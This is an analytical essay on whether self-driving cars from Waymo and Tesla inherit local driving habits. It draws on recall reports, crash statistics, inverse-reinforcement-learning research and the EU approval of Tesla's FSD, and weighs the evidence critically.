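SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that by the middle of that year Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said engineers had been testing behaviours so that passengers would arrive sooner. In December Chris Ludwick, a senior director there, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said the company needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, where a car that is too passive disrupts traffic. His example was a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double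 yellow line. The law forbids crossing the line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars now go round the truck as a human driver would.

In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, watched a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it, moments after they had discussed how human the cars' driving had become. The evidence that a Waymo made a rolling stop is much weaker. A resident told Bindley that a friend had seen one, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

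None of this shows that the cars inherited their new style from human drivers. In The Journal's podcast episode *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?* (2026), Bindley linked the change to regular software updates and said she did not think the cars had picked up rolling stops by themselves. That is a reporter's judgement, but it fits the account of Waymo's managers, who described a goal, a reason for it and a period of testing, much as Tesla did for the rolling stop its engineers programmed in 2020.

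Imitation may have played some part. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco*, Margines said that the human specialists who drive the cars to train them had to balance obeying every traffic law against getting passengers there in reasonable time. If Waymo's software learns from recordings of these specialists, Waymo's instructions to them are a large part of the incentives behind the driving it copies. But engineers could have produced the same behaviour by adjusting how long a car waits before it moves, and Margines did not say which they did. Outsiders could tell the two apart if Waymo published what it changed in each update.

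Waymo's incentives resemble those of a bus driver in Santiago, because it sells rides and a car that finishes a trip sooner can start the next one. Unlike the bus driver, though, Waymo is responsible for every crash in its fleet, and it could lose the right to operate after a bad one. Traffic fines mattered less because, when Bindley was writing, police in California could not ticket a car without a driver. The only consequence of the illegal U-turn for Waymo was an apology through the car's loudspeaker.

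### School buses

The most serious violations since the change involved school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymos stopped but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, though Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

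In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo attributed this to a software change rather than to copying impatient drivers. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

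So the fault came from an interaction between two pieces of engineering, not from a human habit. It still matters for assertive driving, because a car that tries not to be in the way needs a limit on what it will do to get out of the way. The repair stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The recall did not stop the violations. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, has recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta have recorded six. According to The Robot Report, the Austin district wrote in a letter that five of its 19 happened after Waymo had assured it that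 the problem was fixed.

In at least one of the later cases, a person made the mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes a January morning in Austin when a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so an onlooker could have mistakenly concluded that the Waymo had learned to do this from them.

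### The crash record

Waymo publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Each comparison covers the same areas and period for both groups and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026). In September, Waymo (2026) added three months of data.

| Compared with human drivers | To the end of March 2026 | To the end of June 2026 |
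|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | over 220 million | over 270 million |
| Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 94% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 93% fewer | 93% fewer |
| Injury crashes involving cyclists | 84% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Injury crashes involving motorcyclists | 84% fewer | 82% fewer |

In a comment Waymo published, Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan's transport institute, says the method takes care to compare like with like, which is difficult because the data on human drivers come from different sources. The differences are also too large for modest errors in the benchmark to explain.

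They don't directly answer the question about assertiveness, which requires comparing assertive Waymos with cautious ones, but Waymo's totals allow a rough check. The company estimated that its cars had avoided 707 injury crashes by the end of March. If they had 82% fewer than human drivers would have had, that implies about 155 crashes against about 860. By the end of June the estimate was 841 avoided, which implies about 185 against 1,025. In those three months, then, the cars had about 30 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 160. That is again about 82% fewer, although rounding makes the figure approximate. Waymo was reporting 91% fewer serious-injury crashes in late 2025, when Bindley wrote about the new style, and the figure has since risen to 95%.

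A large rise in crashes caused by bolder driving would probably have shown up by now, but other software improvements and expansion into new areas could hide a small one. The human benchmark also includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, so Waymo could give up a fair amount of safety for speed and still compare very well. Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. The school-bus recall, for example, followed 12 citations and no collisions.

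### Does a car have to share local habits?

The main argument for keeping the assertive style is that other drivers exploit a car that always yields. The game supports this, but it also suggests that a little assertiveness is enough and that the car doesn't have to match the boldest drivers in the city. If each driver loses 100 in a crash, yielding becomes the better choice for other drivers once the car pushes in slightly more than 3% of the time.

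Real drivers, however, can see each other and brake. Waymo says its cars can make quick evasive manoeuvres that most people would struggle with, so a Waymo can edge into a gap and back out if nobody gives way. This probably helps explain how the cars became bolder without a visible rise in injuries. Their record is therefore weak evidence of whether people could safely drive the same way. And if drivers learn that a Waymo always brakes in time, they can push in front of it again. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), readers still described cars freezing at minor obstacles and causing traffic jams.

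Margines also argues that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what people expect. He said the company had anticipated a trade-off with safety and found none, although SFist notes that it had not seen the data. In the game, drivers who both know who will go first share a payoff of 2 and never crash, while drivers who each have to guess lose about 1.9 between them. But a car that reliably yields is as predictable as one that reliably goes, so this is an argument for following the local convention, whatever it is. At a four-way stop, drivers take turns in order of arrival, so being assertive means obeying the rule, and a car that won't take its turn causes a stand-off. The argument doesn't support ignoring a no-U-turn sign, because that doesn't make a car more predictable.

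In the game, assertive driverless cars lead human drivers to push in less often. If one car in ten is driverless and pushes in 20% of the time, human drivers do best by cutting their own rate to about 1%, which brings the average back to 3%. Critics of the change could argue that each assertive car instead shifts the local norm, until everyone drives aggressively. For that to happen, people would have to imitate the cars they see, or retaliate against them, rather than work out what works best for them. Both are plausible, but the crash figures can't show whether either happens, because they cover only crashes that involved a Waymo.

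The game gives more support to a complaint about fairness. If human drivers back off to make room for bolder robotaxis, the robotaxis' passengers gain time that everyone else loses. A company that updates its whole fleet at once can also commit to going first in a way that no single driver can. The risks are also unequal between passengers and pedestrians. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. The passenger saves perhaps a second and is in almost no danger, while any mistake would injure the person on foot. The 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries is good evidence that such mistakes are rare, but it doesn't show that saving a second is worth frightening someone.

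These arguments support keeping assertive driving that resolves a stand-off and removing assertive driving that only saves time, such as the U-turn. Waymo chose the new style, so it can in principle adjust that style.

The right amount of assertiveness also depends on the place. A car cloned from drivers whose crashes cost them 20 is too assertive for a city where crashes cost 100. It pushes in 13% of the time, while the locals do so 3% of the time, and until they adapt, its encounters end in a crash about four and a half times as often as theirs. A car moved the other way is too cautious. The local drivers gain by never yielding to it, and once they notice this, they are also going whenever it pushes in. Although it is the most cautious driver on the road, it then crashes in about 3% of its encounters, compared with 1.7% for the locals.

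## Motorway driving in Germany, China and the United States

A self-driving car trained to imitate one city's drivers may drive too aggressively or too cautiously in another. One possible remedy is to keep the driving skill and relearn only what varies from place to place. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using motorway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. Their model came close to reproducing the driving in the Chinese and American recordings after training on very little local data. But the German cars were mostly moving freely, while the Chinese and American cars were mostly in slow traffic, so what the model relearned may reflect congestion rather than national habits.

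### Separating skill from local habit

Lu and colleagues define driving culture as an informal pattern of behaviour that drivers in a community share, which goes beyond the traffic rules and sometimes conflicts with them. They assume that driving combines an "archetype", which is the same everywhere, with a set of weights for the local culture.

The method starts from a reward. A driver who takes action *a* in situation *s* receives

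R(s,a) = Φ(s,a) · w

Here Φ(s,a) is a list of 12 numbers describing the immediate results of the action, and w is a list of 12 weights. The dot means we multiply the lists entry by entry and add the products. If one entry measured progress and another measured distance from the car in front, an impatient driver would have a large weight on the first and a small one on the second.

Drivers also look ahead, so the method adds up Φ over the future, with each later moment counting for a little less:

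Ψ(s,a) = the expected value of Φ₀ + 0.9Φ₁ + 0.9²Φ₂ + …

The total value of an action is then Ψ(s,a) · w, where Ψ is the archetype and w is the culture. A neural network takes in the car's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision in eight directions, over four consecutive moments. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. The model outputs the car's forward and sideways acceleration.

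The researchers first set all 12 weights to 1 and train the network until its accelerations match those of the German drivers. They then freeze the network and adjust only the 12 weights until the output matches a small sample of driving from the new country. This takes much less data than fitting a whole network.

The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but it is close to behaviour cloning because training rewards only a match with the recorded accelerations. The 12 entries need not correspond to goals that a person could name. Because the weights are all 1 in the first stage, any specifically German habits end up in the archetype. If German drivers cared unusually strongly about progress, for example, the network could learn larger numbers for progress. The Chinese weights would then describe how Chinese driving differs from German driving.

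Ψ also contains forecasts of what usually happens after an action. In the frozen network, these forecasts come from German traffic, where moving into the left lane normally lets a car speed up. In a traffic jam, changing lanes this way often doesn't let the car go faster.

### How well the transfer worked

The recordings came from three public datasets: HighD for Germany, DJI for China and NGSIM for the United States. Lu and colleagues trained a model on all the German data, then adjusted its weights using 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data. As a baseline, they trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, on local data alone.

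One drive from each country illustrates the results. In the Chinese drive, the average error in time to collision was 0.95 seconds for the refitted model and 3.43 seconds for an LSTM trained on 30% of the local data. In the American drive, the errors were 0.92 and 3.40 seconds. For forward acceleration, the errors were 0.0054 and 0.0532 metres per second squared in both drives. Two drives are very unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so one pair of figures may be a copying mistake.

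A comparison on 100 randomly chosen cases is more informative. The table gives the root-mean-square error in time to collision, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily.

| Model | Local data used | Error in China | Error in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model with refitted weights | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (US) | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| German model, unchanged | none | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
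| LSTM | 80% | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| LSTM | 30% | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

Refitting the weights clearly helps, but the German model does better with no local data than the LSTM does with 30% of it, which suggests that the LSTM is a weak baseline. It would be fairer to train the LSTM on the German data too, then adjust it with the same 1.33% of the Chinese data. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the reduction in local data needed comes from separating culture from skill and how much from starting with a large German dataset.

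### Country or congestion?

German speeds ran mainly from 54 to 162 km/h, while speeds in China and the United States were mostly between 0 and about 90 km/h. Lu and colleagues sorted the drivers in each country into conservative, moderate and aggressive thirds, based on speed and acceleration. The aggressive third averaged 54 km/h in China, which is the bottom of the German range, and 46 km/h in the United States, a speed at which motorway drivers are usually held up by traffic ahead.

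The choice of recordings explains this gap better than speed limits do. The Chinese dataset was presented as a resource for systems that drive in traffic jams. The American recordings date from 2005, more than a decade before the German ones, so cars and drivers' habits may have changed in between. Much of the German motorway network has no general speed limit, which may be why some drivers there reach 160 km/h. But normal motorway limits in China and the United States are far above 54 km/h, so they don't explain the slow driving recorded there.

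When placed in Chinese traffic, the unchanged German model drove at about the same speed as the locals. Its average speeds for the three groups were 2.2, 6.5 and 15.4 metres per second, while the Chinese drivers' were 2.3, 6.7 and 15.1. If culture explained the difference in speed, the model should have driven faster than the locals. The speeds match partly because the model receives the car's current speed as an input, and partly because a car in a jam can't go much faster.

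Refitting made more difference to acceleration. The slowest third of American drivers averaged 1.1 metres per second squared, compared with 0.6 for the unchanged German model and 1.0 for the refitted one. The higher acceleration could be an American habit, but stop-and-go traffic involves more braking and accelerating in any country.

As a placebo test, researchers could fit one set of weights to free-flowing German traffic and another to German traffic jams. If the weights for German jams looked like the Chinese weights, the weights would be measuring congestion. If German and Chinese drivers still kept different distances on similar roads at the same speed and traffic density, the case for a national difference would be much stronger, but this wouldn't show that law or enforcement caused the difference. Lu and colleagues left traffic regulations, signs and road design out of their study,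 and suggest studying regulations in future work.

An experiment can avoid the problem by giving both groups the same task, so that the task can't explain a difference in their behaviour. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) asked 190 white and 110 Latino Americans to cook onion soup in a simple video game. One cook had onions nearby and could leave some for another cook who had to walk further, but this took time and lowered the helper's own score. In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and white participants gave away 0.14. Inverse reinforcement learning then inferred a higher reward for sharing from the Latino participants' play.

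In the second round of the same experiment, participants took the worse side of the kitchen, where a computer-controlled cook either helped or ignored them. Those it helped gave away significantly more onions when they returned to the better side, while the others behaved much as before. A model trained only on that last round would learn this sharing as a value, although it was partly a reaction to how the participants had recently been treated.

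### Should a car adopt local habits?

Lu and colleagues measure success by how closely the model matches local drivers, and do not evaluate whether those drivers' habits are worth keeping. If people tailgate because the police never fine them for it, the model scores best by tailgating just as closely.

Oliveira and colleagues argue that an AI system should pick up its community's values as a child does, because cultures disagree and a universal moral code for AI is difficult or impossible to write. The argument is good where a habit reflects something the community endorses, but average behaviour is a poor guide to what people endorse. Someone who keeps her own onions might still prefer a robot that shares, and a driver who tailgates might prefer a taxi that doesn't.

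Averages also hide disagreement within a group. The standard deviation of sharing was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among white participants, while the two averages differed by only 0.10. A robot that imitated either group's average would seem too generous or too stingy to many people in that group.

### What behaviour can reveal about goals

Better data on driving would not necessarily reveal what drivers want. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with a person's behaviour in one environment. As Amin and Singh restate the result, a pattern of behaviour π is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action *a*,

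(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for being in each state. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the usual behaviour and under action *a*. I is the identity matrix, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Under this condition, the person could never gain by taking action *a* once and then going back to her usual behaviour. A region of possible rewards normally satisfies it. R = 0 always does, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently.

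Amin and Singh separate this ambiguity into two kinds. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any decision, so the first kind is mostly harmless. The second kind is more serious and arises when two different goals lead to the same behaviour in the environment we observe. For example, a driver who always takes the lake road to work may like the lake, or she may want the shortest route. Watching her set out from somewhere else could tell us which.

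They prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can remove this second kind of ambiguity. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In the first experiments, the person chooses between pairs of states, which identifies the best and worst. In the later ones, the person chooses between staying in a given state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. Nobody can rearrange a country's motorways like this, but the result suggests that an analyst should look for more varied situations rather than more recordings of the same one.

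Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how much two environments can reveal. They consider people who choose better actions more often but not always. For such a person, the reward f for taking action *a* in state *s* must satisfy

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where π(a|s) is how often the person takes the action, λ is how random the choices are, v(s) is the value of being in a state, and E[v(s′)] is the expected value of the next one. Suppose there are 100 states and three actions in each. That gives 300 equations. But we don't know the 300 rewards or the 100 values, so there are 400 unknowns and one environment can't settle them.

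Suppose we observe a second environment where actions have different consequences but the rewards are the same. This adds 300 equations and only 100 unknowns, making 600 equations for 500 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, we can recover the reward except for a constant added to every entry. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test that a computer can run to check whether they do. We arrange the two sets of transition probabilities in a matrix and check that its rank, the number of independent equations, is one less than twice the number of states.

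The same work proves that no number of environments is enough if some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A driver may hate rain, but she can't stop it, so her driving can't reveal how much she hates it. But a dislike that never affects her choices at home won't affect them abroad either, and the work gives conditions under which an incompletely known reward still produces the right behaviour in a new environment.

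They also show that the problem gets easier if the reward is a weighted sum of a few features chosen in advance. The 12 weights that Lu and colleagues fitted don't meet this condition, because they apply to features that the network learned from German driving.

All these positive results require people in each environment to have the same reward. That is a reasonable assumption for one driver on two roads, but not for drivers in two countries with different fines. If each country has its own reward, adding a second country adds 300 equations and 400 unknowns, so the unknowns outnumber the equations by another 100.

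They also assume that people pursue their goals fairly competently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes. It proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. For example, a man who tailgates may be in a hurry, may misjudge how long his car takes to stop, or may even want a crash but lack the competence to cause one.

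The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule it out. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour, and the new explanation is about as simple as the old one. Observing the man in more environments doesn't necessarily help. An analyst therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and these can't come from behaviour alone.

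People work out each other's goals all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share the assumptions needed to do so. An analyst can use those assumptions too, for example that hardly anybody wants to crash.

### Comparing countries to find the effect of a law

We can tell whether a habit is driven by incentives by checking whether it changes when the law or its enforcement does, without working out all of a person's goals. A tailgater who leaves more room when fines go up is responding to the fines, whether or not he also misjudges his stopping distance.

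The police layoffs in Oregon made this kind of comparison possible because enforcement changed while the roads stayed the same. A motorway that crosses a border also allows it, since many of the same drivers face different penalties a few kilometres apart. Researchers could train one model on driving from each side and test both in identical simulated situations. If the models followed other cars at different distances, and only the penalties for tailgating changed at the border, the law would be a likely cause. If they differed in many ways unrelated to the law, the road or the mix of drivers would be a more likely cause.

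Removing the effect of the law from a model is harder, because it requires knowing the size of the private cost, C_r, which can't be worked out from the written rule alone. Suppose two countries both fine tailgaters €100, but the police catch one case in 100 in the first and one in 10,000 in the second (invented figures). The expected fine is €1 in the first country and one cent in the second. An analyst would also need to know about penalty points, insurance premiums and liability after a crash. Drivers respond to the risk they believe they face, so a survey of their beliefs might be more useful than police records.

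If we knew these costs in money, we could write the reward in each country as U minus κ times the cost, where κ converts money into the same units as time and safety. The table applies this to the example with 100 states and three actions.

| Observations | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 300 | 400 |
| Two countries with the same reward | 600 | 500 |
| Two countries with different, unknown rewards | 600 | 800 |
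| Two countries with the same U and known legal costs | 600 | 501 |

The last row looks solvable, but the equations would still have to pass a rank test, and U would have to be the same in both countries, as in the medical example. The analyst would also need separate data on how traffic responds in each country, because a law that makes everyone bolder, as in the merging game, changes what happens when a driver pulls out. The three motorway datasets record how vehicles moved but not what their drivers risked.

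### Giving a model the local rules

A developer can also tell a model what the local law requires. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests how much this helps. It contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States. A model sees images of the scene but isn't told the country. It must infer the country from clues such as number plates and signs, then decide what the scene contains, what will happen next, what the car should do or what a local rule requires. To select questions that depend on the country, the researchers checked whether another country's rules would change the answer for the same scene.

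The tests covered seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small and rather old by current standards. Adding the relevant local rule to the prompt raised overall accuracy by 12 to 19 percentage points. The largest gains were for Japan, where the stop sign is an inverted triangle. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about what Japanese scenes contain rose from 16.4% to 82.4%.

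But part of the gain comes from the rule giving away the answer. For three models, Ma and colleagues also removed the image.

| Model | Image without the rule | Rule without the image | Image and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 65.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 64.6% | 77.7% |

All three models did better with the rule and no image than with the image and no rule. Adding the image to the rule still raises accuracy by 6 to 13 points, so the models aren't just taking the answer from the rule. They are also easy to mislead. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on what the car should do fell from 81% to 65% when it was given an irrelevant rule from the same country's handbook.

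A car can't rely on someone to select the right rule at every junction, so the researchers tried to train the rules into the model. Their method, DriveOPD, uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" has the country's traffic handbook, with the country's name removed, and the "student" has only the image and the question. The student writes an answer. Training then adjusts the student so that its probabilities for each token move closer to the teacher's. The quantity it minimises is

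KL( π(· | x, q, r) ‖ π(· | x, q) )

where x is the image, q is the question, r is the handbook, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Over many questions, the student learns to answer as if it had the handbook.

This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 57.9% to 75.7% and InternVL3-8B from 61.0% to 77.3%, with no handbook in the prompt. Accuracy also became more even across the six countries. However, Ma and colleagues trained the student on the same 5,053 questions they used to test it. The training didn't include the correct answers, but the teacher could work out many of them from the handbook, and the student may have learned those answers one by one. A test on new scenes would show whether it had learned the rules.

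The method mainly teaches written rules, which the researchers compiled largely from Wikipedia. Their notes occasionally mention enforcement or custom. For example, they record that drivers in India must by law yield at pedestrian crossings but in practice slow down and assert themselves. This note can't teach a car how much to slow down, or when a pedestrian will expect it to keep going. Recordings of local drivers contain that information, but they don't show which habits are illegal. Researchers could compare the recordings with the written rules to list the habits that break the law, then check whether each one is rarer where the police enforce the rule.

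## Tesla's driving system in Europe and China

In 2026 Tesla brought FSD to about a dozen European countries and to China, where many traffic rules differ from American ones. The company wants exemptions from European rules, including one that would let the car exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic. Testers in Belgium and China have seen the car break local rules, but most of these violations look more like errors caused by misread signs or unfamiliar rules than habits copied from drivers used to lax enforcement.

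### How Europe approves a driving system

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them afterwards. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle or component before it goes on the road, a process called type approval. The Dutch authority, RDW, handled Tesla's application and warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, because the software differs.

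UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for systems that steer, accelerate and brake under a driver's supervision. It restricts the manoeuvres such a system may start by itself and requires it to remind drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. FSD doesn't meet these requirements. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. Ford used the same route for hands-free driving on motorways.

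An Article 39 approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it, though other member states can recognise it. It covers the whole EU only if at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote in favour.

RDW approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW made over 1,000 test runs and checked how Tesla had collected its data. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had driven about 24 million km without any relevant incidents. At the crash rates in *Article 39*, Tesla's published evidence for its application, European owners driving without FSD would have had about four major collisions over that distance. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the cars break the speed limit, which they could do every day without causing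 an incident.

The review has drawn criticism. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its work and balked at a €365,000 bill. RDW says it investigated independently and did not rely on Tesla's data alone. Outsiders can't fully check this, because RDW keeps manufacturers' commercially sensitive information confidential.

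By 13 November, 11 European countries allowed Tesla's FSD: the Netherlands, Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia (Herger, 2026, *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries*). *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) counts Italy as the twelfth supporter. Germany's transport minister backs approval for the whole EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), and so does France (Reuters, 2026, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*). If all of these states vote in favour, Tesla will be one vote short of EU approval.

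The vote could take place on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, titled after the system's new European name, reports that the European Commission still wants safety changes first.

### What Tesla wants to be exempt from

Tesla asks for five exemptions from Regulation 171. Two, one for motorways and one for all other roads, would let the car start manoeuvres by itself and stop prompting the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver. A third would let the car start a manoeuvre even while it is warning the driver to pay attention. A fourth would permit sharper cornering. The fifth would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to suit surrounding traffic.

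Tesla attributes FSD's conflict with the regulation to how the system works. The network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and chooses its path by weighing probabilities, an approach the company considers incompatible with rules-based regulation.

This objection is reasonable against rules about how a system goes through a manoeuvre, because a network that adjusts its path continuously may have no clear moment at which a lane change begins. It is much weaker against rules about results. Human drivers also learn by watching others, and speed limits still apply to them. A manufacturer can also put a fixed cap on what a network does, as Tesla has done. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far FSD may exceed speed limits in Europe. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the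 maximum fell from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

Five weeks earlier, ETSC had asked the Commission and the member states to reject two of FSD's speed functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) objects in particular to the speed offset, a setting that lets the driver choose a speed above the limit.

### Matching the traffic

To support the fifth exemption, Tesla analysed 708 randomly chosen moments from its European test drives when the car was exceeding the speed limit it had detected. In each, at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way just ahead or behind. Tesla excluded traffic moving below 25 km/h and compared the car's speed with that of the surrounding vehicles in the remaining 680 cases. FSD drove at or below their median speed in 98% of cases. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

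This result is less impressive than it sounds. A car can't drive faster than the one ahead in its lane for long, so any system that keeps a safe distance would often score well. The analysis also leaves out empty roads, where there is no traffic to match, and it can't show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when FSD was speeding.

Tesla presents the feature partly as a correction for misread speed limits. If the car reads the limit as 50 when it is really 70, driving at 65 is legal, and holding up traffic at 50 could be dangerous. That is a good reason to let the car exceed the limit it has detected. But the exemption would also apply when the car has read the sign correctly and everyone else is speeding. Tesla could separate the two situations by looking up the true limit for each of the 708 moments. If the car was within the true limit in most of them, Tesla's case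 would be much stronger.

Where the limit was correct, matching the other drivers can't show that FSD's speed was acceptable. Suppose traffic on a 50 km/h road moves at 60 because the police rarely check it, and FSD passes Tesla's comparison by driving at 59. If enforcement stopped and traffic sped up to 80, FSD would also pass at 79. Like the measure of success Lu and colleagues used for their motorway model, the comparison uses local drivers as its standard, so it can't detect a fault that those drivers share.

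There may still be a safety case for keeping up with faster traffic, as with speeding on American highways, but it needs evidence about crashes. Tesla offers some, mostly from North America. On motorways, FSD in North America had 0.118 major collisions per million miles, while Europeans driving Teslas with modern safety features but without FSD had 0.117. On main roads, the rates were 0.144 with FSD and 0.252 without it. Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons don't account for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may choose to switch FSD on when driving is easier. The figures also cover the system and its human supervisor together, and don't isolate the effect of exceeding the limit.

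### Training on European roads

Tesla has also tried to give the network better examples. Its trained operators drove 1,953,566 miles by hand in Europe to produce what the company calls "Golden Manual" data, which it uses to train FSD. This is a sensible remedy for inherited habits, because operators whose job is to record good driving gain little from the few seconds a commuter saves by rolling through a stop sign.

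As with Waymo's specialist drivers, the result depends on the operators' instructions. If Tesla tells them to keep up with traffic, the system will still learn local speeding, only from cleaner data. The remedy also depends on how heavily Tesla weights the European miles in training and on where the operators drove. Tesla gives figures for eight countries, which account for less than half of the miles and do not include Belgium.

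To test the result, Tesla laid out difficult routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. It had not trained FSD on these routes, and drove them 611 times between June and November 2025. Each encounter with a listed feature, such as a roundabout or a tram, counted as one test, which gave about 233,000 tests. The table shows some of the results.

| Feature | Tests | Passed |
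|---|---|---|
| Giving way to trams | 1,181 | 100% |
| Pedestrian crossings | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Junctions | 73,230 | 99.2% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Motorway exits | 861 | 94.1% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 92.9% |
| Keeping out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 92.9% |

Overall, the car passed about 99% of the tests, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. The car failed 2,267 tests in roughly 22,900 km, or about one every 10 km, but a single mistake at a junction with a traffic light and a crossing may count as several failures. Tesla deliberately chose hard routes, so the car should do better in ordinary driving.

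The car passed if Tesla's safety driver did not take over. The written criteria also require it to obey traffic laws, but a violation lowered the score only if the driver intervened. A car that crept through a stop sign at walking pace therefore passed if the driver saw no reason to intervene. The result depends on the judgement of drivers who may roll through stop signs themselves. The true rate of full stops could be lower than 92.9%, or higher if some drivers intervened too early.

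The bus-lane failures seem more likely to come from a confusing marking on one stretch of road, which the car met on every run, than from a general habit. Tesla's daytime results come in six groups, apparently one for each city. The car failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests in one group, but only 3 of 556 in the other three groups that included bus lanes. A network that had learned to use bus lanes as a shortcut would probably do so in more than one city.

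Failures at stop signs were more widespread, ranging from 1.4% to 11.9% across the four groups that had them. Rolling through the sign could explain some of these failures, but so could stopping too late or pulling out at the wrong moment. Tesla could show which failures involved rolling by publishing the car's lowest speed at each sign.

### The Belgian test

Belgium ran its own 5,000 km of trials before it recognised the Dutch approval. According to EVWire, the trials concentrated on what differs from Dutch roads, including cycle streets and the detection of built-up areas. The Flemish mobility minister then approved FSD in June, as newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads* (2026) reports.

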